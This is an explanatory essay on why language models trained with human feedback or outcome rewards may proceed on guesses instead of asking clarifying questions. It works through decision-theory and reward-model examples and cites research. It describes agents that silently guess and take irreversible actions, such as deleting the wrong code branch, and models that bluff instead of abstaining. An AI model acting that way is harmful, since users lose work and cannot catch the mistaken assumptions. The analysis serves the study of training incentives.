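# Why models trained on human feedback may proceed despite missing information, and what the evidence shows

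## Missing information, clarifying questions and how models are trained

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build assistants on language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Users often leave out something the model needs. A programmer might type "delete the old branch" when the project has three branches (parallel lines of work on the same code) that could each be the old one. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that something the model needs in order to do what the user intends is missing or open to several readings. Models often guess what the user meant and proceed. One explanation is that developers train models by rewarding responses that people like and tasks that end well, so a finished job may be rewarded more than a question. Whether that explanation holds depends on when a question is worth asking and what the training rewards.

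### The options open to a model

The simplest option is to ask a clarifying question about which of the three branches the programmer means. The model could also check when each branch was last changed, which may answer the question without asking her. It could tell her that it is assuming the March branch is the old one, and continue. It could pick a branch without telling her, or it could decline the task. Stating an assumption and guessing silently both count as proceeding, which means answering or acting on an assumption although needed information is missing. Guessing silently is worse, because a stated assumption gives the programmer a chance to catch the mistake if she reads it in time.

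Some requests also allow a response that suits every reading. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender may not know whether the customer drinks alcohol, but he can list everything, though this makes for a long answer. Deleting all three branches would also cover every reading of the programmer's request, but the programmer surely does not want that.

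A language model needs tools to look up or delete anything. A model that uses tools over several steps to carry out a task is called an agent. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, context and tools and runs its actions. The harness limits the model's options. If it gives the model no way to reach the user, the model cannot usefully ask a question, and if no tool shows the dates of the branches, the model cannot look them up. An agent's wrong guess may therefore be due as much to the harness as to the model.

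Proceeding despite missing information can be reasonable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company expects models in agentic settings to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This is sensible, since a coding assistant that asked about every variable name would be tedious to use. The Model Spec itself (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example of the harm a wrong assumption can do, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. To avoid such results, the assistant should reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The two statements are compatible, but they don't specify when a model should start asking.

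### When a question is worth its cost

Statistical decision theorists first worked out how to value information in order to judge whether an experiment is worth its price. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies their method to agents deciding whether to ask the user a question. The value of a question is the expected payoff of the model's best action after the user replies, averaged over the replies the user might give, minus the expected payoff of its best action now. The model should ask if that value outweighs the time and effort the question takes from the user, and should otherwise act on the information it has.

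Suppose that the model has looked at the three branches and ruled one out. The programmer means the first of the remaining two with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Deleting the right branch scores 1, deleting the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the model guesses, its best choice is the first branch, with an expected score of 0.7. If it asks and the programmer replies clearly, it is certain to delete the right branch and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask. The answer raises the expected score by 0.3 before the penalty for asking, so guessing is better only if that penalty is more than 0.3.

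The value of asking depends on the payoffs and on how reliable the answer is. If deleting the wrong branch destroys a week of work, at a payoff of −5, guessing has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. That is worse than leaving both branches alone for a payoff of 0, and the value of the question rises from 0.3 to 1. If the payoffs stay as they were in the original example but the programmer answers carelessly, so that her reply points to the right branch only nine times in ten, the value of the question falls to 0.2.

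Whether a mistake can be corrected matters just as much. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) write that acting at once may be best if the assistant is certain enough of what the user wants, or if the user can easily correct it afterwards. If having to undo a wrong deletion lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.85, guessing yields 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.955, which is better than asking. They note that earlier work on clarification generally assumed that the interaction ends once the assistant acts. That assumption overstates the value of asking when corrections are easy. A user can easily correct an e-mail draft, but not the deletion of a branch whose contents exist nowhere else. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that premature actions by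 agents with tools may lead to irreversible mistakes.

People seem to follow something like this rule, which is one reason to hold models to it. In the first of two experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 participants chose how to respond to questions like the bar customer's. When there were many drinks to list, doubt about the customer's taste made participants more likely to ask. When there were few, doubt made no credible difference, and participants in doubt tended to list them all. In the second experiment, about 120 participants rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to a directive, such as a friend's request for a pot from a kitchen cabinet. The rating for a clarifying question was roughly 20 points out of 100 higher with two closed cabinets than with one. A third cabinet did not raise it further, as one would expect if more doubt doesn't change the decision once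 a question is worth asking. Ratings for asking also rose, but by less, when a mistake would be serious, as when the task was to break down a door with a sledgehammer. The scenarios were imagined, so the results concern what people expect to do, and they may ask less in practice.

The rule has a practical weakness because the user states none of the numbers it needs. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the model estimates them by writing down a probability for each thing the user might want, simulating the user's possible replies, and revising the probabilities after each one. The resulting decision is only as good as these estimates. If the model gives the first branch a probability of 0.95 when 0.7 would be right, it will value the question at 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. It will then proceed when it should have asked, even though it applied the rule correctly.

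### How developers train a model

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably respond to a request. Given a question about the capital of France, it may add the same question about Germany and Italy.

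The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses, and train the model to produce the responses by the same next-token method. People wrote most of the early demonstrations, but other models now write many of them. This stage teaches the model what an exchange with a user looks like, and presumably how often the assistant replies with a question.

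The third stage turns to judgements. For a given request the developers take two responses, and a person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better. A collection of these preference comparisons then serves to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual way of fitting it rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

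P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded judgements as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. Equal scores give each response a probability of one half. A response that scores 1 point higher has a probability of about 0.73, and one that scores 2 points higher has a probability of about 0.88. For example, response A might delete a branch while response B asks which branch the programmer means. If judges prefer A in 73 out of 100 comparisons, A ends up scoring about one point higher than B.

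In the fourth stage, policy optimisation, the model writes responses to a new set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. "Policy" is the field's word for the model's way of choosing what to do. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, this process can exploit its flaws, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

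Lambert derives the solution to this problem, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose that the starting model deletes a branch half of the time and asks half of the time, and that deletion scores one point higher. With β at 2, the optimal model asks about 38% of the time. With β at 0.5, it asks about 12% of the time. Training can thus turn a preference that 27 judges in 100 did not share into close to a fixed habit, and it would favour questions in the same way if the judges preferred them.

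The stages from the comparisons onward make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, an episode is one request and one response, and the reward model scores the response as a whole. The response does not affect what the model sees next, so the reward model scores a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the starting model.

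A later kind of reinforcement learning needs no judgements of quality because it uses tasks whose results a program can check. The model solves a mathematical problem and the program compares the answer with the known one, or the model writes code and the program runs tests on it. The reward is usually 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, not on the steps that led to it. Such rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model, and many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have dropped the penalty for drift. Lambert reports that the computing power developers use for reinforcement learning grew further as coding agents spread.

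In practice, the training stages are hard to separate. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the classic recipe, used about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and policy optimisation on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe of 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, followed by outcome rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The final stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined outcome rewards with preference-based reward models. Leading commercial models now go through many rounds of training, and their developers have not published the full details. If one of these models rarely asks questions, an outsider cannot easily tell which stage caused this.

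### Three claims

The explanation that opened this section runs together three claims:

1. Models proceed when they should ask.
2. Training on human feedback makes this more common.
3. A reward for completion is the cause.

A test supports the first only if it uses requests where a question is worth the interruption and shows that the model guesses anyway. Suppose a model does so in 60 of 100 cases. That would be a real defect, but the rate wouldn't show its cause. The model might have proceeded just as often after pretraining alone, or have picked up the habit from demonstrations that contained few questions. It might be overconfident, like the model that put 0.95 on the first branch, or the harness might have included an instruction not to disturb the user.

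Testing the second claim requires comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback, with the same requests and the same harness. Even a sharp rise in guessing would not establish the third claim, because judges may favour a response for its length, tone or apparent confidence, and questions could become rarer as a by-product. Direct support for the third claim would come from an experiment that changes what is rewarded and holds the rest of the training fixed. The third claim could also be true where the second is false, since a reward for passing tests, which involves no human feedback in the ordinary sense, could discourage questions in a model whose human judges had been happy with them.

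Papers on this subject often move from a claim about how models are trained to a claim about why they clarify poorly. Deng and colleagues, for instance, write that language models learn mainly to answer questions, not to determine when clarification is necessary, and they give this as a reason agents clarify poorly. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments test a remedy, a separate model trained to ask informative questions, which could work even if the explanation were wrong.

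## How preference comparisons can undervalue a question

Deng and colleagues' remark that models learn mainly to answer questions does not identify which part of training would teach them this. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point to the preference comparisons. They base their explanation on what the human judges, or raters, see when they compare two responses.

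### The single-turn hypothesis

A rater usually reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next response. Suppose the assistant says in one candidate that it has deleted a branch, and in another asks the programmer which branch she means. The question would help only after the programmer had replied and the model had acted on her reply, but the rater has to decide before then. Zhang and colleagues argue that these single-turn preferences make it hard to judge a question's value, and that raters may therefore favour a complete but presumptuous answer.

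They present the idea as speculation ("We speculate") and did not examine how raters for commercial models judged questions. They trained small models on labels that take later turns into account, and these models answered better than ones trained on standard labels. This result supports the proposed fix more directly than the proposed cause.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, offer much the same conjecture and express it as a difference between two objectives. Let U measure how well a conversation serves the user's goal. A chatbot that served its users as well as possible would maximise

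E_users [ U(goal, request, whole conversation) ],

while RLHF maximises

E_raters [ U(goal, request, next response) ].

E is an average over users in the first line and over the raters' data in the second. The objectives therefore differ in whose goals count as well as in how much of the future conversation they include. A rater who did not write the request may misjudge what its author wanted, and may like long, detailed responses more than users do. Training on whole conversations would not correct either problem.

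Herlihy and colleagues also expect RLHF to encourage hedging, meaning responses that list many answers for different circumstances. A hedged response to the programmer might explain how to delete each of the three branches. Like a guess, it needs no reply from the user, so a rater can give it credit at once. If the single-turn hypothesis is right, models should ask fewer questions after training, but they may replace some of those questions with long answers instead of silent guesses.

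### What a rater might be judging

The hypothesis needs an assumption about how raters reach their judgements. Researchers who learn rewards from preferences usually assume that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a segment, meaning the stretch of behaviour that the rater sees, is the sum of the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour departs from the best available. The regret of taking action a in situation s is

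regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

V*(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards if the model acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. The best action has zero regret, and every worse action has positive regret. A segment's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps. Both theories predict choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, but one uses partial return as the score and the other uses negative regret.

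Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two scenes of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the scene ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. A rater who compares partial returns prefers the first scene, because nothing bad has happened yet, while one who compares regret prefers the second, as most people presumably would. A silent guess can resemble the first scene, since the rater may finish judging it before the programmer discovers that the wrong branch was deleted.

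In the original version of the programmer's request, there is a 0.7 chance that she means the first branch, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1. Within the single response that the rater sees, the question earns only this penalty, so its partial return is −0.1. Deleting the first branch earns 0.7 on average. Given this difference of 0.8, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer the deletion about 69% of the time.

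If raters judge by regret, the order is reversed. The model's best option is to ask and then delete the right branch, for a total of 0.9, so the question has a regret of zero. Deleting at once has a regret of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so raters should prefer the question about 55% of the time. They see the same two responses in both cases. A single-turn comparison therefore need not undervalue a question if raters consider what would probably follow.

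Some evidence suggests that people do look ahead. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple game played on a board of squares, and found that regret predicted those preferences better than partial return did. Participants in experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues also saw the value of asking a question without having seen a reply, though they were choosing their own responses, not grading someone else's.

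The regret theory assumes that people recognise the best available behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where people have less expertise. It is less clear that raters of chat responses can do this than players in a grid world, who can see the whole board. A rater has to notice that the request has more than one reading, imagine the programmer's reply and estimate what the model would do with it. A rater who notices only one reading will see the question as a delay. The theory also assumes that the model will make the best use of the reply, so a rater who has watched models ignore such replies has good reason to value the question less.

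*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) applies the same distinction to how developers train chatbots. Reinforcement learning usually weighs later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one turn away counts γ times as much as an immediate one. Standard RLHF ends each episode after one response, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Asking the programmer is worth −0.1 + γ and guessing is worth 0.7, so asking is better only if γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0, asking is worth −0.1. Knox and colleagues call the choice of 0 "an unexplained decision", since a conversation has later turns.

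They add that the choice does no harm if raters judge by regret. The reward model then learns negative regret, which already takes the future into account. It would score the question 0 and the deletion −0.2, so a model that picked the highest-scoring response at every turn would ask. The single-turn hypothesis is therefore partly a claim that people's judgements are closer to partial return than to regret when one of the options is a question. The grid-world data cannot establish whether this is true in chat.

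### When raters see the outcome

Zhang and colleagues propose double-turn preferences, in which each rater replies to the model's question and sees its next response before comparing the question with the direct answer. Raters then don't have to imagine how the conversation would continue, but their comparisons can still favour guessing.

In an example with made-up numbers, ten raters each make the same ambiguous request to delete a branch. Seven mean the first branch and three mean the second. If the model asks which one, every rater gets the right deletion after a short delay, an outcome worth 0.9. If it deletes the first branch without asking, the outcome is worth 1 to the seven and 0 to the three, for an average of 0.7. A model that cannot tell which branch a rater means should therefore ask.

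Suppose each rater picks whichever response was worth more to them. The seven compare 1 with 0.9 and choose answer A, and the other three choose the question. A reward model fitted to these choices scores answer A about 0.85 points higher, even though every rater saw the whole exchange and reported honestly on it. The seven are judging how things turned out for them, not whether the guess was a good decision given what the model knew. Knox and colleagues (2022) make a related point about lottery tickets, noting that partial return can favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome.

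The result changes if choices are noisy, so that raters choose less consistently when the difference is small. On the Bradley-Terry formula with payoffs as scores, each of the seven prefers answer A with probability 0.525, because a difference of 0.1 hardly matters to them. Each of the three prefers it with probability 0.29. Overall, answer A wins

0.7 × 0.525 + 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.45

of the comparisons, and the question comes out ahead. Here the indecision of the seven lets the stronger preference of the three show. Answer A would win again if raters were more than about nine times as sensitive to differences in payoff. Real raters probably fall somewhere between perfect consistency and this much noise, so the example doesn't establish that comparisons generally punish questions.

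The severity of a mistake also matters. At the earlier payoff of −5 for a wrong deletion, answer A has an average value of −0.8. Perfectly consistent raters still vote seven to three for it, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much. With the noisy choices above, the question's share of wins rises from 55% to 63%. It cannot rise further, however bad the mistake, because the three raters who prefer the question already choose it almost every time.

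Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain the problem more generally using the term hidden context, which means anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. In the ten-rater example, the hidden context is the reading each rater had in mind. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Comparisons therefore teach the chatbot to leave the grant out, though the information would help a minority greatly and inconvenience the majority very little. A clarifying question likewise helps a minority greatly and slightly inconveniences the majority.

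Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that raters always pick the response they value more. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison against the other responses. With only two responses, this ranking is the same as a majority vote, but with more, the ranking of any two also depends on the other responses.

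The question would rank first by average win rate if the example included three more responses: one that deletes the second branch, and two cautious ones that every rater values at 0.5 and 0.4. Answer A would beat each of its four rivals in 70% of comparisons. The question would still beat answer A in only 30%, but it would beat the response that deletes the second branch in 70% and the two cautious responses every time, for an average of 75%. Whether comparisons favour a question can therefore depend on which other responses the developers include.

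Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking does match average value, except for some unusual distributions, if hidden context shifts the value of every response independently and according to the same distribution. A choice between asking and answering tends to violate this condition, because the value of an answer depends heavily on what the user meant, while a good question is worth about the same whatever the user meant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

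Developers can avoid this problem by collecting numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to such ratings by least squares learns their average, which would be 0.9 for the question and 0.7 for answer A. This works only if raters can put their judgements on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a common scale by simulating users whose intended answers they already know. They score a response by the share of these users who end up with the right answer, and they break ties in favour of the direct answer. In the ten-rater example, the question would score 1 and answer A would score 0.7. If each simulated user had voted instead, with ties going to the direct answer, answer A would have won by seven votes to three. Part of the benefit that one might credit to the extra turn therefore comes from averaging the scores.

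Another remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The figure was 13% when each response was scored by the low end of its range, though accuracy in judging helpfulness was two percentage points lower. They did not test this on clarifying questions. In principle it should favour them, because answer A has a low end of 0 and the question does not, but such a cautious reward might also favour asking about readings that hardly anyone intends.

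### Whether a fixed reward gives a model any reason to ask

The problems so far concern how people's judgements become a reward. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues object to how that reward is then used. In reward learning, developers first estimate what people want and then train a policy to maximise that estimate. Nothing the policy does in the second phase can change the estimate. Suppose the learned reward gives 0.7 for deleting the first branch and 0.3 for deleting the second. If the policy asks the programmer which to delete, the reward will give the same values after the reply. The reply cannot change the best action, so the value of information is zero and asking only takes time.

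The proposed alternative is the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it as a two-player game in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and have the same reward function. At first only the user knows this function, so learning about it helps the assistant earn more reward later, even though nobody rewards it for asking. Shah makes the same point in his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, about learning from surroundings that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

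The argument is sound for a machine whose reward does not depend on what the user says, but a language model's reward usually does. The reward model's weights are fixed after training, but it scores each response based on the preceding conversation. If the programmer has written "I mean the March branch", a good reward model gives a high score for deleting the March branch and a low score for deleting another. Her reply changes the reward model's input, and therefore which action is best. What she wants is then an unknown fact about the situation, which the model can find out by asking.

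A policy trained on whole conversations against such a reward could therefore learn to ask. It would receive −0.1 for the question and 1 for the right deletion, a total of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for guessing. Training on single responses removes this incentive, because the episode ends after the question and the policy never receives the 1. Even then, the policy can learn to ask if raters liked questions enough for the reward model to score them highly. The fixed reward is an obstacle only when the conversation never reveals what the user wants, for example because she has a preference that she hasn't mentioned and that no question brings out.

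Lengthening the episode creates another problem, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores. This is harmless when every episode contains one response, but a conversation with a clarifying question contains two, so any number added to every score counts twice. Suppose asking totals 0.9 over its two responses and guessing scores 0.7. If every score were 0.5 lower, asking would total −0.1 and guessing would score 0.2, so the policy would guess. If every score were 0.5 higher, asking would total 1.9 and guessing would score 1.2, so the policy would ask. The raters' comparisons fit all of these scores equally well.

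In a 2023 paper on this problem, Knox and colleagues warn of an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging a task. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, they compared two ways of using the learned function, one of which treated it as a reward to add up over time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the direction of the bias correctly predicted the better one in 73 of them. Adding examples of what happens after a task has ended, when the reward is zero, moved the scores closer to the right level without fully correcting them.

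Assistance games would avoid separating learning the reward from acting on it, but they are hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues claim to give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. A simpler option for chatbot developers is to reward whole conversations and set the level of the scores carefully, which can restore much of the incentive to ask questions.

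### Changing what raters see and what they are asked

These problems are not inherent in human feedback, because developers write the raters' instructions and decide how much of a conversation raters see. They could ask raters to judge whether a response was a good decision given what the model knew, regardless of what the raters had in mind. All ten raters in the example would then compare 0.9 with 0.7, and those who judged accurately would prefer the question.

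Simply telling raters to reward questions could make a model ask too often, because policy optimisation amplifies even a mild preference. Raters would need guidance on when a question is worth the interruption, and the comparisons would have to include clear requests, for which raters should prefer a direct answer.

There is evidence that instructions can change what raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three interventions with people who compared short drives in a game where a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. The first showed participants the partial return or regret of each drive, the second trained participants to judge by one of these measures, and the third changed only the wording of the question. The first two brought judgements close to the intended measure. Rewording the question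 had a significant effect only for some measures and in some settings.

These results support the reply in principle, but applying them to chat would take more work. Developers could not show raters the regret of a real response, because computing regret requires knowing the reward that the comparisons are meant to reveal. Training also has limits, since participants in a follow-up experiment who had learned to judge by one measure did not conform to it when they had to apply it to a new domain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this to fatigue. Chat raters constantly switch domains, perhaps from a travel plan to a deleted branch within minutes.

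Comparing whole conversations would spare raters some of this effort, but whole conversations take longer to produce and judge, since someone has to answer each question before the comparison can begin. Zhang and colleagues had simulated users answer the questions instead of human raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely adopted preferences over several turns.

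## How rewards for finished tasks can discourage asking, and what else could explain the behaviour

Developers now also train agents on outcome rewards, such as 1 for code that passes its tests and 0 for code that fails. The tendency to finish a task despite missing information could therefore come from a stage of training that involves no human feedback, and it might persist even if developers solved every problem with human comparisons.

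An outcome reward can discourage questions even though it does not penalise them directly. Whether it does depends on what happens after the agent asks, how the developers grade an unfinished task, and how often the agent asks in the first place.

### When nobody answers

A developer can train an agent on outcome rewards with just a task, some tools and a program that checks the result, so there may be no user to answer questions. Suppose a programmer's request is to delete a branch, but it doesn't make clear which one. If the agent asks and nobody replies, the episode may end with no branch deleted and a reward of 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so training favours guessing.

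With the earlier payoff of −5 for a wrong deletion, a guess that is right 5% of the time has an expected value to the programmer of 0.05 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.7. But the outcome reward is 0 whether the agent deletes the wrong branch or deletes nothing, so training favours a guess that she would reject.

Some environments let the agent continue after a question goes unanswered. Asking first and then guessing earns the same expected reward as guessing immediately, so training does not directly discourage asking, even though it doesn't help. Asking becomes a disadvantage if the agent has a limited number of steps or if the developers penalise long attempts.

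*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw in coding benchmarks. These benchmarks usually supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asked about it. Benchmarks are not training environments, though developers can build both from the same kind of task. Outsiders can't tell how often questions go unanswered when developers train the leading commercial agents.

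Developers also have a good reason to train on complete instructions. A test is unfair if it checks for something the agent had no way of knowing, and a developer who wants reliable rewards will discard tasks with such tests. An agent trained on the remaining tasks never needs to ask, so it would not learn to ask even if a user were available.

### When holding back earns nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about factual questions, comparing language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no marks. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

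Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. They would state the threshold in the instructions, so that the model knows how confident it has to be.

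Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of tests. They add that this kind of scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Benchmarks influence a model only if its developers train it in ways that raise its scores. A scoring rule affects the model much more directly when developers also use it as the training reward.

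In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four abstained less than before training. On a set of 246 problems that people had checked, none abstained more than 2% of the time.

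Shi and colleagues also trained the models with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models then abstained on 73% to 90% of the checked problems, while the smallest stayed at 1%. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell, by as much as ten percentage points on one set of 40 problems. No human rated any response during this training, so the experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards alone can make small models less likely to abstain, at least in mathematics. It does not show that such rewards make models ask less, because these models had nobody to ask.

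Unlike abstaining, asking leaves the task open. Let q be the probability that the model succeeds after the user replies. Ignoring any penalty for asking, the expected score under the simple scoring rule is q for asking and p for guessing. If the programmer replies clearly, q is 1 and p is 0.7, so asking has the higher expected score even though "I don't know" still scores zero. The proof that abstaining is never the best choice therefore does not apply to a question that someone will answer. If nobody will answer, a question that ends the episode scores the same as an abstention.

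A penalty for wrong answers also makes questions more valuable. If p and q are both above the threshold, the reply raises the expected score by (q − p)/(1 − t). In the programmer's case, the gain is 0.3 with no penalty and 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, guessing has an expected score of −2, so a model should abstain if it cannot ask. Asking would give it an expected score of 1.

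The argument is also limited when the user's meaning is unclear, because Kalai and colleagues define an error by looking only at the prompt and the response. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the prompt or the response shows that this is a mistake, and they leave such cases for future work. Their argument explains why a model might bluff about a fact it does not know, but it can explain why a model deletes the wrong branch only if we also assume that the grader knows what the user meant.

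### When training has no questions to reinforce

Asking can be the best available action and still not become more common, because reinforcement learning mostly learns from what the model actually tries. The problem is easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

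The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If an agent asked a question in 1% of its attempts, about 95% of groups of five attempts would contain no question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used groups of this size. In a group without questions, the algorithm can only compare guesses with each other. Making a failed guess less likely slightly raises the probability of every other response, including questions, but does not favour questions in particular.

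Hard tasks make this worse. If each guess has a 5% chance of success, all five attempts fail in about 77% of groups. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. If one guess succeeds, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The lucky guess then has an advantage of 2 and each failed guess has an advantage of −0.5, so the agent learns mainly from the lucky guess.

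Even when one attempt in a group asks a question, it may get no more credit than a lucky guess. Suppose that one attempt asks and succeeds, two guess and succeed, and two guess and fail. All three successful attempts have an advantage of about 0.82. Asking proves better only over many groups, because it succeeds more reliably than guessing. The agent has to ask often enough for this difference to accumulate.

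Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLEAT* that sampling attempts only from the current policy can miss questions that are useful but rare. They therefore start some attempts with a chosen question and let the agent continue freely from the same point in others. Comparing the results shows whether the question helped. The method also gives the agent examples of asking that it might never have produced by itself.

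### When outcome rewards would teach asking

Outcome rewards should encourage questions if a user replies and the agent cannot complete the task without the reply. The agent must also sometimes ask questions during training and be able to use the replies. Asking should also carry a penalty, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid asking questions when a request is already clear.

The tasks in HiL-Bench meet the first two conditions. Trinh and colleagues had trained annotators put three to five gaps in each coding or database task by leaving out information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can call a tool that returns the missing information if its question is about one of these gaps. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the information.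 An agent rewarded for passing these tasks would therefore have a strong incentive to ask.

Trinh and colleagues did not test whether this incentive is enough, because they rewarded useful questions directly when they trained a model. They argue that neither training on pass rates nor RLHF penalises an agent for "confidently solving the wrong problem". This is true only in the sense that an agent that fails the tests by solving the wrong problem earns the same 0 as one that stops and does nothing. If a user replies and the tests check what that user wanted, a wrong guess earns less than asking.

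Li and colleagues trained a model on outcomes with a simulated user that replied to its questions. The user was played by GPT-4o, which was given the intended meaning of each question in the dataset. A typical ambiguous question asked for a figure from a company's accounts without naming the year, when the table covered two years. After training on the outcome reward alone, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 87.3% when it was also rewarded for asking at the right time and for asking informative questions.

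In this case, having a user who replies was therefore not enough to teach the model to ask. Guessing may have worked too well, since a guess between two years can easily be right and the outcome reward gave partial credit for overlapping words. Only 16% of the questions in the dataset were also ambiguous. The model may have asked too rarely at the start for the algorithm to reinforce asking. Each result comes from a single training run, which cannot separate these reasons or show how much the results would vary. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) are also uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can teach agents to ask consistently, and they reward the questions themselves.

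### Explanations that do not depend on the reward

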